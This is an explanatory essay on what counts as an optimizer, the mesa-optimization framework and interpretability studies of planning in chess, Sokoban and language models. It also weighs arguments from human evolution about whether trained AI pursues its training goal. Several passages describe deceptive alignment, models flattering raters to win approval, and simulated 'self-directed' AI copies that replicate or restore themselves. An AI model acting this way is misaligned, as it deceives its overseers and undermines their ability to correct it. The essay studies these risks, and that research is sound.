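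Yudkowsky accepts that this makes optimization depend partly on what the observer knows. He remarks that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human mechanically, without mentioning goals. Filan considers this dependence a serious defect, because a programmer with the source code can also compute a program's behaviour mechanically, and the programmer most needs to know whether the program optimizes.

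Yudkowsky also treats a highly optimized outcome as strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. Another reader gave a case where this fails. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits of optimization, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

### Internal search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function, and that explicitly represents that function. Because this definition depends on internal structure rather than behaviour, a program that finds each chess move by search is an optimizer, but a gigantic table that lists the same moves is not.

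Gradient descent meets the definition, since it searches through parameter values for those with a low training loss. It could also produce a network that meets the definition, such as one that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimization, with the training algorithm as the "base optimizer" and the network as a "mesa-optimizer". Programmers choose the base objective, which training uses to compare networks, but nobody writes down the mesa-objective, which the network uses to compare its own options.

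The two objectives can differ without any sign of it in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors earns the same reward as one that searches for routes to red things. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the two agents go to different places. Hubinger and colleagues call making the mesa-objective match the base objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" means making the base objective match what the programmers want.

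A network that does not search has no mesa-objective, and Hubinger and colleagues think that image classifiers generally do not search. Such a network still has what they call a behavioural objective, the function that its behaviour appears to maximize. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though it may be trivial. They expect a system that searches to have a more meaningful one, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for behaviour that coherently pushes towards one goal.

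### Selection and control

Abram Demski, whom Filan credits with the bottle-cap example, thinks "optimizer" covers two kinds of process, which he calls selection and control in *Selection vs Control* (2019).

A selection process can try any option and get feedback on each one, and only its final output matters. An engineer training a network, for example, does not mind if the first thousand versions are useless. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, and each adjustment affects what it can do next.

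A chess program is a control process because it gets only one attempt at each game, but it chooses each move by selection, comparing many possible continuations in its model of the game. A robot can plan the same way, but its model may be wrong, so it can get poor results in the world even if it is very good at finding the best plan in the model.

Demski admits he has no precise definition of selection or control. He considers defining selection as optimization whose intermediate results don't matter, but natural selection is a counterexample, since every organism along the way lives or dies. He also considers whether control requires that earlier choices change later options. A gambler who chooses repeatedly between slot machines with fixed odds doesn't change the machines, but Demski still counts this as control because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull.

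Demski's main criticism of Hubinger and colleagues is that their definition includes selection but excludes control. A plant has no explicit target and compares no plans, but it achieves complicated results in varied surroundings. A trained network could do the same, and Demski thinks it could be severely misaligned without any internal search. Without search, though, it could not work out how to deceive people by comparing possible plans. So evidence that a network does not search rules out this danger but does not show that the network is harmless.

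### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), drops the idea of an optimizer that acts on something else and looks at the whole physical system. An optimizing system has three features:

- It tends to move towards a set of target configurations.
- It does so from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction.
- It still does so if something disturbs it on the way.

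Flint's main example is a short program that computes the square root of 2. The program stores an estimate x, starting at 1, and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2). The first slope is −4, so x moves to 1.004, and eventually settles at about 1.414. If someone overwrites x with 5 while the program is running, the next slope is 460, x moves down to 4.54, and the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable while they were running.

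The program reaches 1.414 from any starting point between 0 and about 15.8, but not, as Flint claims, from any number the computer can store. From −1 it goes to −1.414, at 0 the slope is zero and it stops, and from 30 each step overshoots by more than the last. The program still fits the definition, but with a smaller basin than Flint gives it.

A team of people building a house also fits, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion do not fit, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap does not fit either. The target would be the states in which the water is inside the bottle, but the basin is no larger than that, because water that gets out does not return. Flint responds to Filan's liver example that a person earning money is part of an optimizing system, but it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the part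 "doing" the optimization.

Optimizing systems vary in how much disturbance they can withstand. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many places, but a barrier can stop it. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. But adding the robot makes the system easier to redirect, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top instead, and no change that small would redirect the ball alone.

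*Defining optimization* accepts that its definition puts a rolling ball in the same category as a team of builders, which many readers will find odd. It reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting cases.

### Eight cases

The entries below apply each account to the same cases, including some that its author did not discuss. One can calculate a number of bits for anything, so the entries for optimization power show whether describing the case as optimization improves on a mechanical description.

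| Case | Optimization power | Internal search | Selection or control | Optimizing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Adds nothing | No | Neither | Yes |
| Bottle cap | Adds nothing | No | Neither | No |
| Thermostat | Adds little | No | Control | Yes, together with the room |
| Tree | Useful | No | Control | Yes, together with soil and air |
| Natural selection | Useful if one ranking fits | Disputed | Selection | In some populations |
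| Gradient descent | Useful | Yes | Selection | Yes, if it converges |
| Fitted regression line | Adds nothing | No | Neither | No |
| Chess program that searches | Useful | Yes | Control, with selection inside | Yes, against opponents it usually beats |

A regression line is optimized but does not optimize. Suppose least squares gives the line y = 2 + 3x. At x = 4, the line gives 14, and the calculation involves no comparison with other answers. If someone changes the slope to 5 after the fitting is finished, it stays at 5, but if gradient descent is still running, later steps bring it back to 3. This correction makes the fitting process an optimizing system. Flint puts a trained face-detection network in the same category as the fitted line, although training may have adjusted millions of its parameters.

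Natural selection is the hardest case. A Hawk–Dove population returns to half hawks after a disturbance, so it is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. In the simplest continuous model of the lizards' rock-paper-scissors game, a disturbance moves the population onto a different cycle and nothing brings it back. A push likewise leaves a satellite in a new orbit, and Flint does not count the satellite as an optimizing system. The lizard types also replace one another in a cycle, so they can't be ranked by which replaces which, and Yudkowsky's measure has no natural ranking to use.

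### Does evolution search for fitness?

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of a base optimizer, while warning that the analogy is loose. In *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, Fowler argued that evolution does not meet their definition, for two main reasons. First, nothing in nature explicitly represents fitness, whereas a programmer can write down a training loss. Second, the direction of selection depends on the current population, as with the lizards, so there may be no fixed function that evolution climbs. Fowler compared this to a theme park's "lazy river", where pumps push a ball round a level loop forever.

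The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that any two things differ somehow, but a difference matters only if an argument depends on it. For example, evolution gave people toenails, which machine learning did not do, but nobody's argument about AI depends on that difference. He thought nobody's argument depended on Fowler's differences either. Suppose one computer calculates a loss and then updates a network, while another makes exactly the same updates using a shortcut that never calculates the loss. They produce the same network, so it cannot matter which of them represents the objective.

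Byrnes also gave a real example of such a shortcut. One line of code repeatedly replaces y with

y(1.5 − xy²/2).

This is Newton's method for finding 1/√x. If x is 4 and y starts at 0.4, y becomes 0.472, then 0.498, and approaches 0.5. Byrnes describes the code as minimizing |x − 1/y²|, which falls from 2.25 to 0.49 to 0.04 in these steps, but the code never calculates that quantity. One could equally describe it as minimizing the distance from y to 1/√x, which also falls. The code determines where y ends up, but it is consistent with more than one objective function.

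Fowler's point about a moving target also applies to some machine learning. Byrnes mentioned AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Its opponent kept changing as it learned, but few people would deny that its training was optimization. Fowler said that this example greatly weakened the original argument, and agreed that the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented probably needs changing. Fowler still saw a difference, because a programmer can find and edit the rule for checkmate in AlphaZero's code, but nobody can do that with a rule for fitness in nature.

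Byrnes suggested that Hubinger and colleagues included the requirement in order to avoid the triviality problem. It would be better to require only that one can work out the objective fairly directly from how the process works, without first running it. This looser condition would also avoid the problem. Newton's method and gradient descent meet it, and a brick does not. Natural selection meets it in the simple models, where one can state each type's fitness for any mix of types before knowing which type will spread.

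Byrnes is right that explicit representation makes no difference to what a process produces, but whether the target moves can make a difference. An argument that assumes selection has steadily raised some fixed quantity fails for the dusty zebras, because their mean fitness falls. Byrnes answers that the arguments from human evolution to AI concern stable traits, such as the desire for friendship, and not traits that cycle, but this has to be checked for each argument.

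### Do trained networks search?

Researchers have two main tools for studying whether gradient descent produces networks that search. Both use activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A linear probe is a simple formula trained to predict some fact from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and see whether the output changes.

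#### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. The network receives a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. They chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. The best line in each puzzle included at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

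If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on the square where the third move lands. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations for that square with those from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They did the same for 61 other squares, leaving out the few with an obvious role. The largest effect among these squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

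This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. It is not yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Later work partly filled the first gap. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves, although its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead, so a network can contain a mechanism for finding the best move and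 still play a different one.

#### Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck permanently by pushing a box into a corner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no explicit model of how moves change the board and no planning algorithm, though they let it repeat its internal computation three times before each move.

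Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting.

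To test whether the agent uses these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never used" and the start of the long route as the next step. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

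| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, random change | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random changes varied widely between attempts, but the gap is large in most comparisons. The agent clearly uses the routes. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists largely of examples of the agent appearing to drop a blocked route and find another. The experiments also found plans, but not a function that scores them. The agent is therefore a strong candidate for a mesa-optimizer under Byrnes's looser condition, but nobody has shown that it explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in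 a simple version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

#### Language models

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also gives a theoretical result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It describes a transformer with k layers that searches a graph, or set of linked points, by following one path as far as it can and then backing up. The transformer can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps with 5 layers and 33 with 8. Gradient-based training can produce it if the training data are suitably chosen examples with the reasoning steps written out. The result shows that training can produce search, but not that training on ordinary text does.

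Researchers have studied rhyme in ordinary language models. A model writes one token at a time, so choosing a rhyme before starting a line may help it end the line with that rhyme. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this and represents the planned rhyme at the line break.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in three families of openly available models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let it write the second. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe just after it. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of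 attempts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Changing the outputs of five of the model's components, along the path from the rhyme word to the line break, had about 90% of that effect.

In every other model they tested, the same replacement had almost no effect. These models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, even though the probes could also detect it at the line break. Without patching, the probes would have suggested planning at the line break in all three of the largest models. According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* (2026), by Maar and colleagues, found a similar result with a different method for most open models with up to 30 billion parameters.

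Even the result for Gemma-3-27B does not show that the model searches. The model prepares for a later word by carrying a rhyme forward to the line break, but the experiment does not test whether it considers several possible endings and picks the best. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also write rhyming lines, but without using the line break in this way, so one cannot tell from a finished couplet which mechanism produced it.

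## The argument from human evolution to trained AI systems

Evidence that a network plans leaves open what it plans for. Developers train a system for some purpose X, and it is natural to expect a capable system to end up pursuing X. The best-known reason for doubting this comes from human evolution:

1. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. For example, many of them use contraception.
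3. Therefore, a system that developers train for X need not pursue X.

People who use the argument give the human case special weight because they know of no other case in which a process of this kind produced general intelligence.

### Three conclusions

"Need not" can cover claims of very different strength:

- *Possible:* a system trained for X can end up pursuing something else.
- *Likely:* it probably will.
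- *Likely and sudden:* it probably will, and the difference will appear abruptly when the system becomes much more capable, after a period in which it seemed to pursue X.

A single case in which training for X did not produce pursuit of X is enough to show that such training doesn't always produce it. The claim that it never does is probably false too, because the world's eight billion people likely include someone who knows what inclusive genetic fitness is and tries to maximize it.

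One example is weak evidence of how likely the outcome is, unless whatever caused it in humans is also present in AI training. The claim that the change would be sudden requires a further premise about timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky supplies one, arguing that farming did not break the link between human behaviour and fitness, but that contraception and other technology then broke it very quickly by evolution's standards. Writers on AI safety call the corresponding event in AI a "sharp left turn".

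Critics often dispute that the outcome is likely or would be sudden, while defenders reply that it is possible, so the two sides can disagree for a long time without contradicting each other.

### Did evolution optimize humans for fitness?

Natural selection does not always raise mean fitness, as the dusty zebra example showed. Some critics go further and argue that fitness only measures the strength of selection and was never its target.

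Their example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose one gene has a light and a dark allele, and of 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder chooses which moths reproduce, and picks all 36 with two light alleles, 36 of those with one of each and 8 of those with two dark ones. If each chosen moth contributes equally to the next generation, the light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%, and a light allele is about 1.4 times as fit as a dark one. This ratio measures how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. It would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness, because a breeder who liked dark moths would have made the dark allele fitter.

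The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. Most peppered moths in England were once pale. Dark ones spread when soot blackened the trees around industrial cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Selection can also reverse without any outside change. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill their competitors and take over. Once every survivor is immune, the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that don't make it become more common. The antidote is then a waste too, and once no bacteria make it, producing the toxin is an advantage again.

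On this view, evolution favoured many traits in humans, such as wanting food, sex and friends and caring for children, and humans still have them. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack Davis between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, makes the same point by comparing nature to a farmer. When a farmer breeds cows for milk, nobody insists that the farmer is "really" breeding them for fitness. Simplicia argues that if we describe nature the same way, human evolution looks much more like a process that produced the traits it selected for.

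Defenders reply that cause and effect run in opposite directions in breeding and in natural selection. The breeder's taste determines the fitness of each allele. In the wild, no one selects the moths, and a colour spreads because moths that have it leave more offspring. The favoured colour changed twice in England, but each time it was the one that helped moths survive and reproduce. Similarly, when a program learns Go by self-play, the tactics that work change but the objective of winning does not.

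The critics reply that the Go program receives a signal for winning after every game, so training pushes it steadily towards winning. Animals receive no signal about the spread of their genes. They feel hunger, pain and affection, which contributed to that spread in varying degrees.

Both descriptions fit the history, just as one line of code for Newton's method fits more than one objective function. But if the critics draw up their list of favoured traits by looking at what humans now want, then "evolution got what it selected for" is true whatever humans want, which is the triviality problem again. Simplicia therefore needs the list to be predictable. She claims that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about the frequencies of their genes. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have predicted this, and adds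 that they could also predict what today's language models will care about, which would be something humans have no word for.

The redescription is also less reassuring about AI than it seems, because developers, unlike evolution, have intentions. Suppose developers want true answers but reward the answers that human raters like. A model that seeks the raters' approval is pursuing exactly what training favoured, but it will still tell people pleasant falsehoods.

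### Do humans pursue fitness?

Contraception is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. Long before the pill, parents limited family size by killing infants or letting them die of neglect. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden on the move, have fewer children than neighbouring farmers, who can put children to work. Most people today still want children. In one survey from 2022, 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted any. Critics of the argument conclude that people have always weighed children against other things, and that modern contraception did not change this.

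This evidence counts against a sudden break, but it does not show whether humans pursue fitness, because having fewer births can increase fitness. If three of four children survive in one family and two of eight survive in another, the smaller family leaves more descendants. People who have plenty of food and safety but only one child or none are better evidence on that question.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by Jacob Cannell, rejects the premise. Cannell argues that one should judge the outcome by the species, not the individual, and that a species of billions is a success by any reasonable genetic measure. Evolution works by trying many imperfect variants, so some individuals can be expected to have no children. Failure would have been a species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing and die out, and archaeologists have found no such species. Cannell concedes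 that this evidence is biased, since humans would not be here to look if their ancestors had failed in that way.

A large population shows that human desires have so far led to enough children, but not that people pursue fitness. Bacteria are far more numerous, and they don't pursue anything. The size of the population is therefore compatible with the most careful version of the argument. According to that version, the same desires that led to many descendants in the conditions in which they evolved lead to fewer in modern conditions. Many countries now have too few births to replace their populations. People who cared about fitness for its own sake would also behave quite differently from most people. Men would pay large sums to donate sperm, for instance.

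A commenter on the essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* observes that human reproduction is far better than chance and far below the possible maximum, so how far humans have departed from fitness depends on which comparison is used. The essayist replies that there are trade-offs, since evolution could have given humans a stronger desire for babies but did not. Trade-offs would explain part of the shortfall from the maximum, but the ones foragers faced do not explain why rich people have small families.

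How much the human case should worry anyone about AI depends on the same question. Doomimir suggests that a good future might require specifying an AI's goals to 100 bits, or about one possibility in 10³⁰. By that standard, a system that matched its training goal only as closely as humans resemble fitness maximizers would be a disaster. Simplicia suspects that the target is larger and that a rough approximation would keep much of the value, and human birth rates can't settle their disagreement.

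### What evolution changes and what training changes

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion about AI requires an inference from evolution to AI training. Quintin Pope disputes this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), mainly by arguing that evolution and AI training act on different things.

| | Humans | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What determines how learning works | Genes | Training code |
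| What stores the results of learning | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| What the optimizing process changes | Genes | Weights |

Evolution shapes the rules by which a brain learns and the circuits that make some experiences rewarding. People acquire their beliefs and desires by learning during their lifetimes, not directly from evolution. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights that store what a network has learned.

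For this reason Pope argues that modern humans are more like a fresh copy of the untrained system, trained on different data, than like a trained system that has met new conditions. For example, nobody is born wanting ice cream. A child tastes it, circuits that respond to sugar and fat produce a reward, and the child then wants more. A network whose weights no longer change after training cannot acquire a new preference in this way. Behavior usually differs more between two systems trained on different data than within one system that meets new inputs, so comparing ancient and modern humans would exaggerate how far a trained network is likely to stray.

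This is a strong objection to using the size of the human departure as a forecast, but the departure still happened. The circuits that reward sugar evolved by selection in one environment and now operate in another, where they respond to things that harm people. Some AI training is similar, with a reward model in place of those circuits. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall in answer quality in their experiments mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. So the human case may be a better guide to reward models than to the networks that learn from them.

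A related objection is that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which biologists introduced in 1964, so evolution could not have rewarded them for caring about it. A language model, by contrast, reads a great deal about human values during training and can form a concept of them. This removes one obstacle to the model pursuing those values, but it does not show that training makes the model pursue them, since a model can have a concept of many things it does not pursue.

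### Supervision and breeding

The feedback also differs. Natural selection depends only on how many copies of its genes an organism leaves. Simplicia compares this to a game with very few rewards, in which many sets of desires would do equally well, so the set that evolves depends on accidents of the environment. Developers can give a model feedback on as many examples as they like. She argues that billions of examples of what a model should output leave much less room for surprising solutions, and that the simplest function that predicts the next word of web text is probably just a predictor of web text.

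Doomimir grants that training data can shape behaviour in some cases. If someone searches for the shortest program that does arithmetic correctly on numbers up to a googol (10¹⁰⁰), the program they find will probably be correct on larger numbers too. But he thinks this result is specific to that task, test and search method, and does not justify the general rule that a system trained for X will want X.

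Simplicia thinks that "we train for X and get X" holds for some X and some kinds of training but not others, and that developers can learn to predict which cases work. As evidence, she points out that people have deliberately bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. She expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would stay roughly friendly as they became smarter than people.

Doomimir answers with two cases in which selective breeding had unintended results. When researchers selected insects for small group size, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of laying fewer eggs. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia accepts both cases and blames breeders who had not thought about what they were selecting for. The hen case supports her diagnosis, since a breeder who understands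 the problem can select whole coops instead of single hens, but it also supports Doomimir, because the breeders discovered the problem only by looking at the hens. The two really disagree about whether developers will be able to notice an equivalent problem in an AI system before it matters, and evidence from hens and human evolution can't settle this.

### Why the human leap was sudden

The important fact for the claim of suddenness is that human abilities grew enormously while human genes changed little. Pope attributes this growth to culture. In most species, he argues, what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic change carries over. Humans also pass on what they learn through culture.

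He estimates the effect with deliberately rough numbers. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection takes one step. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to the next generation, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this estimate, the leap came from passing on some of the huge amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation.

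The contrast with other animals is slightly overstated, since young songbirds, for example, learn their songs from older birds. But the explanation requires only that other species pass on far less than humans do.

AI developers do not discard learning on this scale. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than millions of short-lived learners that leave behind only a slight change to the training code. Pope says that to repeat the human leap, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human aims, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to drawing lessons about car safety from a company whose cars explode because it uses land mines as hubcaps.

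Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but each leading model also uses much more computation than the one before. Reusing the old computation would therefore bring a modest gain, not a billionfold one. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, and one method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer one. Later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation.

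Pope accepts that AI could progress rapidly if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out data that make them more capable. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance, and he expects current alignment methods to keep working reasonably well through them. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* replies that, on Pope's own account, humans made their leap by exactly these mechanisms. The mechanisms are indeed similar, since in both cases the products of one round of learning improve the next. Pope has shown that the speed of the human leap is no guide to the speed of an AI one. Whether an AI leap would be dangerous depends on how well the methods for controlling AI systems keep working through it, which he argues separately, using experience with AI rather than evolution.

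### What remains of the analogy

Pope concludes that once we know the mechanism behind the human case and find that it doesn't apply to AI, nobody should cite evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. The *Response* objects that this standard would exclude most arguments from similar cases, because no two cases share every mechanism. Pope's rule is sound where he has identified the whole cause, as he may have done for the speed of the human leap. But the gap between human desires and fitness has a more general cause as well, one that isn't peculiar to genes. Selection can favour a desire because of its usual effects, and the desire can persist when those effects change.

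*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects instead that direct evidence about AI should now overwhelm the analogy with evolution. The analogy may have been reasonable in 2005, when there were no capable AI systems to examine. It argues that relying on the analogy now is like estimating the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million, which would be absurd when there is direct evidence about the war itself. That is right about existing systems, but people who worry about much more capable future systems cannot examine those yet, so they have to extrapolate from something. Current AI systems are still usually the better starting point, because they share far more with their successors than humans do.

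Some defenders accept most of this and use the analogy more narrowly. They say that evolution makes it easy to notice that AI training selects for behaviour and leaves open the motive that produces it. Anyone who has noticed this can then argue about AI directly, without relying on evolution. This seems the best use of the human case, because it treats the analogy as a source of hypotheses, as biologists treat optimality models when they have not yet checked the genetics.

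By Steven Byrnes's rule, a difference between two processes matters only if an argument depends on it, so the objections affect some claims more than others. The claim that divergence is possible does not depend on whether training changes weights or genes, so Pope's table does not weaken it. The claim that divergence is likely does depend on how directly training acts and how much feedback it gives, so differences in these greatly weaken the inference from humans. The claim of suddenness depends on a store of wasted learning, which AI training mostly lacks. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes sets out the case from evolution that capabilities generalize further than alignment, then argues that human evolution is not a great analogy for advanced AI.

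### A popular book and a set of lecture notes

The argument reached a wide audience in 2025 through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They use evolution to show that the link between what a process selects for and what its products want can be complicated. They list further complications that could separate an AI's goals from its developers' intentions. Some would appear only after the AI had reflected on and corrected itself, and others only after AIs had built new AIs. They conclude that removing every complication is unrealistically difficult, and that nobody should attempt it with anything like the present level of understanding.

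Critics objected that evolution was not trying to give humans any particular goal, while developers try to give AI systems particular goals and can test and adjust the systems as they go. Some thought animal breeding would be a better comparison and supports a much more tentative conclusion. Defenders replied that these critics had treated the analogy as the only support for the book's strong conclusion, when the book bases that conclusion on its whole list of complications.

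The reply is a fair reading of the book, but if evolution shows only that such complications can arise, then each item on the list needs its own evidence that it will arise in AI systems and that developers will fail to fix it. Another difference may favour Yudkowsky and Soares. Evolution had an enormous number of organisms to experiment with, and the failure of any one did not threaten the rest. Developers of a very powerful AI might not be able to recover from a comparable number of failures.

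A person can reject the argument from evolution without rejecting the book. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book, disagreed with some of the reasoning, and thought there were more than enough other grounds for its conclusions.

The human example has also entered teaching material. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes from an undergraduate course in London, uses it to explain why a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the training loss. Hanada says that evolution "optimized" (his quotation marks) humans for leaving more offspring, but that humans act on objectives of their own, such as pleasure, love and curiosity. He gives contraception and the taste for sweet food as cases in which these objectives no longer match that of leaving offspring. More generally, he says that a mesa-optimizer's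 objective only has to agree with the training loss on the training data, as the red and blue doors illustrated.

The human example works well for that point, which is only about what is possible. Hanada then moves on to deceptive alignment, in which a model that knows it is in training behaves as its trainers wish so that they will not change its objective. Humans are not an example of this, because our ancestors did not know about natural selection and did not have children to hide their real goals from it. Evidence for deceptive alignment has to come from AI systems, and Hanada cites an experiment on one.

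### Selection among deployed AI systems

A separate claim about evolution and AI involves no analogy. It is that AI systems now undergo selection in the literal sense. This requires three conditions:

- The systems differ from one another.
- New systems inherit some of those differences from old ones.
- The inherited differences affect how many copies or successors a system has.

Suppose a company offers two versions of an assistant, and customers renew more often with the one that flatters them. The company runs more copies of that version and builds its next model from it. Flattery then becomes more common, although nobody decided that it should and no training step rewarded it. The Price equation applies directly, with the number of copies as fitness and flattery as the trait.

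The inheritance condition is the least certain. Copies of a model have identical weights, so inheritance among them is perfect. A new model trained from scratch inherits only what passes through its training data, its design or the outputs of earlier models. People also choose which systems to copy, so the process may be closer to breeding than to natural selection. It will favour good behaviour only as far as those people can recognize it.

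In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates that problem. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value and an effect on the model's score in an alignment test. Models with higher scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value, so the word doesn't imply an intention to deceive. When beliefs' effects on the score are uncorrelated with their true values, the share of deceptive beliefs rises from a quarter to about 35%, and the average true value is still about zero at the end. When the correlation is perfect, no deceptive beliefs remain.

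In another version, 10% of beliefs come from a cluster with high scores and negative value, and the final share of deceptive beliefs is about 32%. Eicher finds this rise troubling, but the initial share of deceptive beliefs is probably above 10%, because some beliefs from a "neutral" cluster also have positive scores and negative value. The comparison that starts from a quarter is cleaner, and it shows how selection on any imperfect measure spreads whatever raises the score.

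Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI systems that benefit people. They argue that families of AI models already replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing resources and money. In their model, an "aligned" copy spends some of its resources on helping humans, while a "self-directed" copy spends everything on replication. Helping humanity as a whole gives a family no advantage over its competitors, because a richer human population can support them just as well. The dusty zebra example is the reverse case, in which the whole herd shares a harm.

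Alignment can still spread as a form of insurance. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so they may all fail together, and humans may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that in a normal generation an aligned copy leaves 2 successors and a self-directed one leaves 3. In one generation out of five there is a general failure, after which humans restore every aligned copy and no self-directed ones. If a family inherits a probability f that each copy is aligned, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of its growth per generation:

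0.8 log(3 − f) + 0.2 log f.

The family's long-run growth is highest at f = 0.6, at a factor of about 1.82 per generation. A fully aligned family grows by 1.74, because it gives up too much growth in normal generations. A fully self-directed family grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out.

The advantage disappears if humans cannot tell the two kinds of copy apart well enough. In this example, the best value of f is zero if humans mistakenly restore more than about 43% of the self-directed copies, or if those copies can restore themselves at that rate. Lo and Zhao prove that their model has a threshold of each kind, and that selection favours no alignment once either is crossed.

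Selection can also undermine these conditions. AI systems may become better at restoring themselves, and more of them may have to share a limited amount of human help. Identifying aligned systems takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have an incentive to leave the work to others. Even when some alignment persists, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining. In the model, people have some protection if AI systems cannot recover without human help, because a shrinking human population leaves those systems more exposed to failures.

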